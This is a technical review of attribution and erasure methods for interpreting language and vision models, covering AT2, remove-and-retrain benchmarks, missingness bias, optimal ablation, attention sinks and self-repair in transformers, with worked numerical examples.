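wᵢ = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to source i)

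The sum runs over every head in every layer. The attention to a source is the total weight on its tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. Only the coefficients θ, one per head, need training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started with equal coefficients, which averages all the heads, and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured effects of random removals. They used 2,000 training texts with 32 removals each, or 64,000 forward passes.

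The main text and an appendix describe the removal differently. The main text describes an attention mask that makes the model ignore a source in all heads and layers, while the appendix describes setting the attention scores to zero. A score of zero doesn't remove a token, so the main text is more likely to be right.

Heads differ widely in how useful they are. In one passage, the football kicker Neil Rackers scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. When Phi-3.5-mini listed these distances, head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to the three numbers in the passage, whereas two other heads attended to unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

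Two measures serve to compare the methods. The first resembles comprehensiveness, but uses log-probabilities:

top-k drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all but the k highest-scoring sources)

The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all sources, not only the top ones. The experimenter removes many random sets of sources, each time adding up the scores of the sources that remain and measuring the probability of the answer. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities. For example, if three sources score 3, 1 and 0, removing the first should lower the probability more than removing the second, and removing both should lower it most. A method that finds the most important source but scores the rest at random can have a high top-1 drop and a low linear datamodeling score.

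Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about documents. They also attributed the answers of a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to its own reasoning. On both measures, with k set to 5, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many removals. It consistently beat a gradient-based method and averaged attention, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

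These results qualify the scepticism about attention weights that followed the 2019 experiments. A weighted combination of heads can predict the effect of removing a source, even in a model where the plain average can't. But AT2 had an advantage over averaged attention and gradients, because it learned its weights from the same kind of removal that the test uses. If masking were a flawed way to remove information, the flaw would affect both the training and the test.

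Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard passages before the model answered again. On HotpotQA, which mixes two relevant passages with distractors, selecting passages this way improved the answers more than selecting them by averaged attention or by ContextCite with 32 removals.

The AT2 paper describes two limits. AT2 uses attention weights to score each source separately, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of sources. Attention weights also reflect the model's whole predicted distribution, not just the token it generates. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may score the evidence for "dog" as important to an answer that contains only "cat".

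AT2 also needs access to attention weights, which providers of closed models don't usually give. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate on prompts and responses alone, though they describe the result as observational, not causal.

### Cost and the question each method answers

| Method | Computation for a new text | Question it answers |
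|---|---|---|
| AtMan | One pass per token or chunk | How much less likely is this text if the model attends less to this token? |
| Sentence suppression | One pass per sentence | How do predictions in each later sentence change if the model can't attend to this one? |
| Sentence resampling | 100 or more continuations per sentence | How would the reasoning go on if this sentence meant something else? |
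| ContextCite | 32 to 256 passes | How much does this source add to the text's likelihood, averaged over random removals of the others? |
| AT2 | Less than half a pass, after training | What would random removals probably show? |

Training AT2 takes as much compute as 2,000 ContextCite attributions with 32 removals each, or 250 with 256 removals each. It is therefore worthwhile for a service that attributes thousands of answers from one model, but not for a researcher with a handful of puzzling outputs. Resampling takes by far the most compute. For a trace of 144 sentences, generating 100 continuations per sentence takes about 30 million tokens if the continuations average half the trace's length. Suppression processes about 600,000 tokens for the same trace and generates none.

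### What to hold fixed when text is generated

The answers to these questions also depend on how an experimenter treats the words that the model has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution state five things:

- the number it explains, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- what it holds fixed;
- the output it explains, such as one token or a whole answer;
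- the process that generated the output;
- the features that can receive a score.

Holding something fixed means leaving it in the forward pass at its real value and never removing it. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive a score, the credit goes to "black".

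Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores of the first kind as if they were scores of the second. In an experiment with 120 short factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total score and the question only 25 per cent, so a reader might conclude that the question hardly mattered. Excluding the generated words also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens (rank correlation 0.63), and explaining a token's log-probability instead of its probability changed it even more (0.47). Nguyen used Integrated Gradients throughout, so the percentages don't carry over to suppression, but suppression involves the same choices about whether to include generated words and whether to explain probability or log-probability.

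Holding earlier words fixed has its own drawback, because it can hide the passage's influence on later words. In the football example, Phi-3.5-mini first wrote that the shortest field goal was 21 yards, then listed all three distances in a second sentence. When an experimenter explains the second sentence and holds the first fixed, the model can copy "21" from the first. Removing "21" from the passage may then barely change the probability of the second sentence, although the number originally came from the passage.

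Nguyen adds that a test of such scores should recompute the probability of the original text, because generating new text measures something different. If the model writes "He made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards" after a source is removed, the facts are the same, but the probability of the original wording may have fallen sharply. New text has to be compared by meaning, and because sampling is random, one new answer is weak evidence, so Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations for each sentence.

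## Unfamiliar inputs and arbitrary replacements

An erasure score compares a normal run of a model with a run on an altered input or activation. The altered version, such as a sentence with a gap, a photograph with a black square or a head that outputs only zeros, is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model processed in training. If removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.38, the score is 0.53 whether the model lost evidence or reacted erratically to a strange input.

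### Retraining after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. Its accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the necessary information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its not having been trained on such images.

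They built a benchmark for explanation methods on this result, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"):

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the method, the faster accuracy should fall.

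Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat random selection.

Retraining also changes the question, as a small example from the same paper shows. Each input x has 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10, with the label positive if z > 0

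The values z, η and ε are random, and the vector a is zero outside the first four features. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The accuracy of a least-squares classifier fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. The original classifier does use the other 12 features to subtract the noise η, which they share with the first four, although Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall in accuracy as an error of the test. A retrained classifier can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone.

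ROAR thus measures how much information about the label the features contain, whereas erasure without retraining measures what one trained model depends on, mixed with its reaction to unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the explanation describes, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the benchmark has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps. The full comparison also took five training runs on each of 540 altered datasets, which would require far too much compute for a large language model.

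### What a score on an unfamiliar input reflects

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual complaint is too weak. They say that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is always clear, because the experimenter replaced some words and that changed the output. Training on such texts would have produced a different model.

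Their own argument is that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. On inputs that training did not cover, however, the output depends heavily on factors that the data did not determine, such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's choice of settings. They call a score that reflects these factors "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

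Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask token, and the classifier has learned nothing about that input. Each word's score is then

score = p(positive, given the word) − p(positive, given the mask token)

Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a probability of 0.95. The score is 0.45 if the mask token gets 0.5, and 0.05 if it gets 0.9. Training runs that differ only in their random seed could produce either score. The ranking of the words stays the same here, because every score subtracts the same mask-token probability. In a full sentence, each removal creates a different unfamiliar input, so the ranking can change too.

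Under this argument, the score still correctly measures how a particular model responds to a mask token, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of what the model learned about the word.

### Five ways to remove words, compared

Some removal methods may make the input less unfamiliar than others. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different seeds, on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it labels sentences from film reviews. They then used five methods to remove a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens. Each method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how strange each method makes the input.

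| Removal | What happens to the chosen tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | No token can attend to them | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A mask token takes their place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | The rest of the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa on SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros takes their place | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT on SST-2) |
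| Averaging over substitutes | A language model fills the gaps in many ways | Regularly more than 10 points below the best |

The good result for the mask token weakens Kim and colleagues' objection that the token never appears during fine-tuning, since exposure to it in pretraining seems to be enough. Attention masking, applied here to the whole network at once, leaves no placeholder for the other tokens to attend to.

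Averaging did worst, although Covert and colleagues consider it the only form of removal consistent with probability theory. A likely reason is that when half or more of a text is missing, a language model fills the gaps with fluent words about something else, which mislead the classifier. The errors would then come more from these misleading words than from unfamiliar text, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how far an input lies outside the training data. The result is also weak evidence about removing a single word, where the context still constrains the substitutes.

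### Training on inputs with words removed

Hase and colleagues propose making altered inputs familiar to the model. During fine-tuning, they add to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but with a random 50 to 95 per cent of the tokens removed. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method then made almost no difference. The only significant difference they report is 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

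The training also changed the results for explanation methods. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and improves each one step by step.

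| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on removals |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary model but loses to it on the model that handles missing words sensibly. The negative numbers mean that a few selected words made the ordinary model more confident than the whole text did. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness that random search could reach fell from 55.78 on the ordinary model to 31.62 on the other. Hase and colleagues explain that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find some set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Explanations of the ordinary model can therefore look better than explanations of the other model.

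They do not claim that this training eliminates the influence of seeds. The training also produces a new model, so it helps a developer who can choose how to fine-tune, but not an auditor who must explain a model already in use.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same idea to pretraining. Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, learns to restore masked text. Each token is masked with a probability t that varies from 0 to 1, so the training texts range from intact to fully masked. The report uses "validity" to mean that the model has trained on the altered states that define a score. It also requires "agreement", which means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance. Training with masks provides validity but doesn't ensure agreement. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of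 open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those figures also reflect other design changes, so they don't isolate the effect of training with masks.

### Missingness bias in images

For images, the unfamiliarity can push predictions in a consistent direction, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. (This is a different Jain from the one in the dispute over heat maps.) They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When they removed half of the patches at random, its predictions over the whole dataset shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, evidently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

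A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid, so it can't skip missing regions. A vision transformer treats each patch as a token that carries its position, so an experimenter can drop some tokens and run the model on the rest. Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Its predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes. For the flatworm image, it predicted "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug". ResNet-50's prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions had little to do with the original class.

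The bias also affected explanations. LIME for images needs a colour to replace the hidden regions. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different colours, its top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. ViT-S needs no replacement colour because the tokens for hidden regions can be dropped.

Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing greatly reduced the problem, while ViT-S behaved much the same with or without such training. This is good evidence that dropping tokens disturbs this kind of transformer only mildly. It may not hold for language models, where the order and number of tokens carry more meaning and deleting tokens can lower scores by several points, as it did for RoBERTa.

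### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and correct what comes out of it. They measure the bias by how far removal changes the frequency with which the model predicts each class:

missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on altered inputs, class frequencies on intact inputs)

In the main example, a vision transformer correctly detects a brain tumour, but masking parts of the scan that do not contain the tumour changes its prediction to "healthy". If a model labels half of all intact scans "healthy" but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms.

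Their correction, MCal, is a linear function of the model's logits z:

R(z) = Wz + b

Only the matrix W and the vector b are new. To fit them, Sridhar and colleagues pass altered inputs through the unchanged model and use cross-entropy loss to train the corrected output to match the class that the model predicted for the intact input. This loss is convex in W and b, so training does not get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Suppose that masking adds about 2 to the logit for "healthy" whatever the scan shows. Then W can leave the logits unchanged and b can subtract 2 from the "healthy" logit. A masked scan with logits of 1.5 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour" ends up with −0.5 and 1, so the label returns to "tumour". The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each missing fraction.

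They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, which combines decision trees, for tables. MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did better than fine-tuning the whole model on altered inputs, though fine-tuning did better on the brain scans, with a bias of only 0.00067. On those scans, LIME and SHAP also found more sufficient explanations for the corrected model, and accuracy on intact inputs did not fall. XGBoost has built-in support for missing values, but using it seemed to make the bias worse on two of the three tables.

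Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs, but two details of their method call for caution. Their bias measure compares only overall frequencies, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score of zero. The correction is also trained to preserve the predicted class after features are removed, even when those features were the decisive evidence. Because the correction receives only logits, it can't restore that evidence, but it can make the model look less dependent on a feature than it is.

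MCal also works best with small sets of labels, because it learns m² + m parameters for m classes. That is 6 parameters for two labels and about ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A simpler version with one factor per class avoids this quadratic growth, but its correction is cruder.

### Judging erasure by erasure

Researchers commonly test an importance ranking by removing the top-ranked features and checking whether the prediction changes. If removal itself distorts the output, it distorts the test results too. Jain and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50 with four rankings: its own LIME explanations, those of a second ResNet-50 with a different seed, those of ViT-S, and a random ranking. All four flipped predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the model's own explanations did best, followed by those of a second ViT-S with a different seed, which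 is the order a working test should give. After ResNet-50 was trained with missing patches, the test also separated its rankings.

A method can also score well on a test by optimizing for it directly. In nine of ten comparisons by Hase and colleagues, random search achieved better sufficiency than LIME, by up to 21.5 points. Random search uses no theory of how the model works. It tries different sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency score. This is fine if the reader wants to know which words are sufficient. But it is circular to treat the score as evidence that the model relied on those words when it answered the intact text, because they were chosen to maximize that score.

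Checking one removal method against another, as in Value Zeroing's blank-out test, is less circular than checking it against itself, though it can't reveal a weakness they share. If a ranking obtained with zero vectors also predicts the effect of masking attention, its success can't be due only to a quirk of zero vectors.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which concerns models that estimate heart function from ultrasound clips, suggests a reference point that involves no ranking. It removes the region that experts have marked, here the ventricle, to test directly whether the model uses it. The result still depends on how the region is removed. Altering the ventricle only in the two frames that experts had annotated led to the opposite conclusion from altering it throughout the clip. The other frames presumably show the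 same ventricle, so altering only two withholds less information. The study also recommends a filling that keeps the local image statistics but destroys the structure, to avoid adding a conspicuous patch.

### Replacing an internal activation

Erasing a head or a hidden unit raises the same difficulty further inside the network. Zero looks neutral, but an activation may normally stay far from zero, and the later layers have learned to expect its usual range. Experimenters choose among five main replacements:

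- Zero.
- The mean of the activation over many inputs.
- A resampled value, which the same component produced on another input drawn at random.
- A counterfactual value, from an input that differs only in the relevant respect. Swapping in such a value is also called an interchange intervention.
- An optimal constant, the fixed value that does the least damage on average.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or pushes later layers into states that never occurred in training. An importance score should measure deletion, and the optimal constant is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum:

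a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between f(x with the component set to a) and f(x)

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less, because the average damage over several constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

Two toy components show how much the methods can differ. In each, the activation a takes two values equally often. The table gives the mean squared change in the output.

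| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is 4 or 6, and the output is a | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a is −1 or 1, and the output is a² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 25 of the 26 points come from moving the activation away from its usual level of 5, and only 1 comes from losing the information about which value it had. In the second row, the output is 1 whichever value the component takes, but replacing that value with the mean still does harm because the mean is 0, which the component never takes. Resampling avoids this problem, but as the first row shows, it often inserts a definite wrong value where an intermediate one would have done less harm.

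Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced the output of each attention head and each feed-forward block in turn. The counterfactual values came from the same sentence with other names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median) |
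|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing could be avoided without giving the model any extra information about the prompt, so the paper's definition counts that share as spoofing.

Scores close to those from counterfactual replacement are a reasonable sign that a method is good, but not proof. Methodological studies, including one by Zhang and Nanda, support counterfactual replacement because an input with nearly the same words seldom disrupts the model's processing. However, it needs pairs of prompts that match almost token for token, which are easy to write for names in a template but hard to write for most behaviour. It also leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share.

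The optimal constant can similarly miss a head's contribution. If the head supplies the same information on every prompt in the set, such as that the next word should be a name, a constant can supply it too, and the head scores zero. Zeroing would detect that contribution. The right score depends on whether the experimenter wants to know what the head does for this kind of prompt or how it distinguishes one prompt from another.

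Among attention erasure methods, Value Zeroing replaces a token's value vector with zeros, while masking a token's attention score in effect replaces its value vector with the weighted average of the other tokens' values. This resembles mean replacement, but the average comes from the same text, and neighbouring tokens may already contain some of the missing content. Masking is therefore less disruptive than zeroing in one respect, but it removes the token's content less completely.

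### Scores that fit only one replacement

Testing every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = gradient × (normal value − replacement value)

The formula includes the replacement, so an estimate made for one replacement may not be valid for another. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, checked this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which is not a transformer but has only 604 classes of connection, few enough to test each one directly. The estimates' rank correlation with the measured effects of mean replacement was 0.872 when they were calculated for mean replacement, but 0.126 when they were calculated for zeros. A mismatch can therefore badly distort the order of the connections with little effect on which ones are identified as important, since both versions separated the important connections from the rest fairly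 well, scoring 0.970 and 0.933 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Dhawan also found that averaging a connection's signal over the film under test leaves information about that film in the replacement, so the main experiments used the mean from films with motion in other directions.

Language models give similar results. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns to rank a model's components by importance. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, replaces the others with activations from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The paper compares this method with gradient-based ones on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, first using the second prompt's activations as replacements and then using zeros. The learned ranking did well in both settings.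 Gradient methods that had been strong with the second prompt did much less well with zeros, although AttnLRP held up better than Expected Gradients.

The result is steadier partly because Arora and colleagues trained their method separately for each replacement, so it learned from the same operation that the test used. Replacing every component with activations from the second prompt makes the model almost always prefer the second prompt's answer, while setting everything to zero makes it prefer each answer about half the time. The raw numbers from the two settings are therefore not comparable, so Arora and colleagues rescale one of their measures.

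### Attention sinks

In an attention layer, removal is riskiest for attention sinks. The usual explanation for sinks is that the softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, even when no token is useful to it. A head can keep its output close to zero by putting most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector. The first token is convenient for this in a causal model because every later token can attend to it.

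On this account, masking a sink makes an inactive head active again. Renormalisation inflates the other weights, as in the earlier worked example with the sink-like token, and the head adds a large-norm vector to the residual stream, built from tokens it had mostly ignored. A knockout that covers every head in several layers can cause this in many heads.

Several of the knockout results fit this explanation. Hiding the first token damaged the predictions of GPT-2 and GPT-J regardless of what the token was, but did not markedly damage those of the Mamba models, which have no softmax. In the robot model π0.5, most of the loss from hiding the text came from hiding tokens that contained no instruction, including the start-of-text token.

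Renormalisation can't explain all the damage from removing a sink, though. Cunningham and Muça Cirone made Llama-3.1-8B worse at predicting text by shrinking a sink's value vector, which leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. Zeroing a sink's value is therefore not a harmless alternative to masking its score. Running both edits on the same token would show how much of the damage comes from the inflated weights and how much from the missing vector.

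*How Language Models Process Negation*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, deals with the problem by always letting a token attend to the first token and to itself during knockouts. Each row of weights keeps its usual sink, and every token has something to attend to. But if the first token is part of what the experimenter wants to hide, it stays visible, as "Beats" does in "Beats Music is owned by". Putting a neutral token at the start of the text avoids this, provided the model uses that token as its sink.

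Sinks also occur outside the first position. In the study by Suharitdamrong and colleagues, the last token's late attention to a video went mostly to a few sink tokens within the video, so exempting only the first position would have missed them. Checking the attention weights before choosing what to block is safer. Many studies compare a knockout with a control that hides the same number of random tokens, but if the tokens of interest include a sink and the random ones do not, the remaining weights grow far more in the knockout than in the control. Choosing control tokens with the same total attention weight as the knocked-out tokens makes the growth equal.

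## Redundancy, interaction and self-repair

Removing a component can give a misleading importance score even when the model's activations stay in distribution, because the effect depends on what the other components can do without it.

### Two cases in which single erasures fail

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and a review contains two informative words, A and B. If either word is enough for an output of 1, erasing one leaves the other, so each scores 0, even though erasing both lowers the output to 0. If both words are needed for an output of 1, erasing either one lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1. The scores then add up to 2, although erasing both words lowers the output by only 1.

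The Shapley value, which averages a word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added, splits the credit evenly in both cases. If either word is enough, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. If the classifier needs both words, only the second word added raises the output, and each again gets 0.5. The values now add up to the joint effect, and neither word looks irrelevant. But the values are the same in both cases, so they don't indicate whether deleting A would change the label.

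| Case | Fall in output when only A is missing | Rise in output when only A is present | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The classifier needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first number in each row measures whether A is necessary for the output when everything else is present, and the second measures whether A is sufficient by itself. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of these two numbers, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

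The interaction brings the difference back. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define it for two components as

interaction = effect of erasing both − effect of erasing A − effect of erasing B

A positive value means that the components can substitute for each other, and a negative value means that they depend on each other. Measuring it takes one extra run per pair, but pairwise measurements can miss redundancy in larger groups. If three words are interchangeable, erasing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and their importance shows only when all three are erased.

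Sufficiency tests can also mislead. Feng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text until only a nonsensical fragment was left, and the model stayed confident. The fragment was sufficient for the model, but that doesn't establish that the model relied on those words when it processed the whole text. The fragment was also out of distribution.

### Spare heads and layers

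Transformers contain a good deal of redundancy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the output of one attention head at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Of the encoder's 96 attention heads, only 8 significantly changed the BLEU score when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it.

A score near zero can mean that a head does nothing useful or that other heads do the same job. Removing heads together helps to separate the two cases, since performance drops once all the heads that do the same useful job are gone. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads with a gradient-based estimate of importance and removed them, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads, and a BERT classifier 40 per cent, without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when more were removed,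 although most of the heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time.

Redundancy varied between layers. Most layers worked about as well with a single head, but reducing the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence to one head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points, from 36.

Newer models also tolerate large removals. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed whole attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 32 or 36 layers, starting with the layers that changed their input least. Removing eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Removing 16 often caused severe losses. For example, Mistral-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 0.836 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

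Llama-2 kept its accuracy on one set of film reviews whatever the researchers removed, but this is little evidence of robustness because its accuracy started at 0.494, about chance for two labels. The order of removal also matters, so the result doesn't imply that a model can do without an arbitrary set of eight layers.

Removing attention layers can also change how a model reaches its answers while barely changing its accuracy, so accuracy alone can understate what those layers do. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on the yes/no questions only from 0.777 to 0.765. But the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112, meaning that deleting the words LIME ranked highest now affected the model's predictions much less.

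### Backup heads in GPT-2

In self-repair, later components change their output after a removal, whereas the spare components in the cases so far could have been working all along. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair in a task that Li and Janson later used, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the answer is "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

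Three heads in the late layers appeared to produce the answer. They attended from the last position to "Mary" and copied the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To remove these heads, the researchers replaced each one's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences have in common but removes the information about which name is correct. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although the researchers had expected the model to fail.

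They then searched for heads that directly affected the output after the name movers were removed, and selected the eight strongest. Four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers even in the intact model. The others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

Gong and colleagues measured the handover on the same task with a somewhat different set-up. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The heads therefore resemble the case in which either word is enough, but only partly, because the backups already contributed before the name movers were removed.

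### Comparing direct and total effects

To detect self-repair, an experimenter needs two measurements of the same component. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is what happens to that logit when the component goes and every later part of the network recomputes. For a head at the last position, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally. Record the answer's logit, the head's output and the scale by which the final normalisation step divides.
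2. Multiply the head's output by the matrix that turns the final representation into logits, using the recorded scale. The entry for the answer is the direct effect.
3. Replace the head's output, for example with its output on another text, and run the rest of the model again.
4. Subtract the old logit from the new one to get the total change.
5. Subtract the change in the head's direct effect from the total change.

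self-repair = total change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result is a net figure, because later components may also work worse without the head's output. A value of 0 could therefore mean that these components did not respond or that repair and damage cancelled out. The comparison also gives little information about early layers, which act mostly through later ones and so have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

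In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied this comparison to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind language model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, removing an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

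Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout caused self-repair. Chinchilla 7B also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of layers on selected facts. They tested several model families, mostly on a million tokens of training text, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. It might offset most of a head's effect on one token and almost none on the next, and sometimes the logit was higher than before the removal. An average repair rate is therefore a poor correction for any individual score.

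### When the repair is only a change of scale

Part of this "repair" involves no component taking over. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the final representation by a scale that grows with the vector's length. (This is separate from the renormalisation of attention weights.) Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S as the scale before the removal and S′ as the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

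change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

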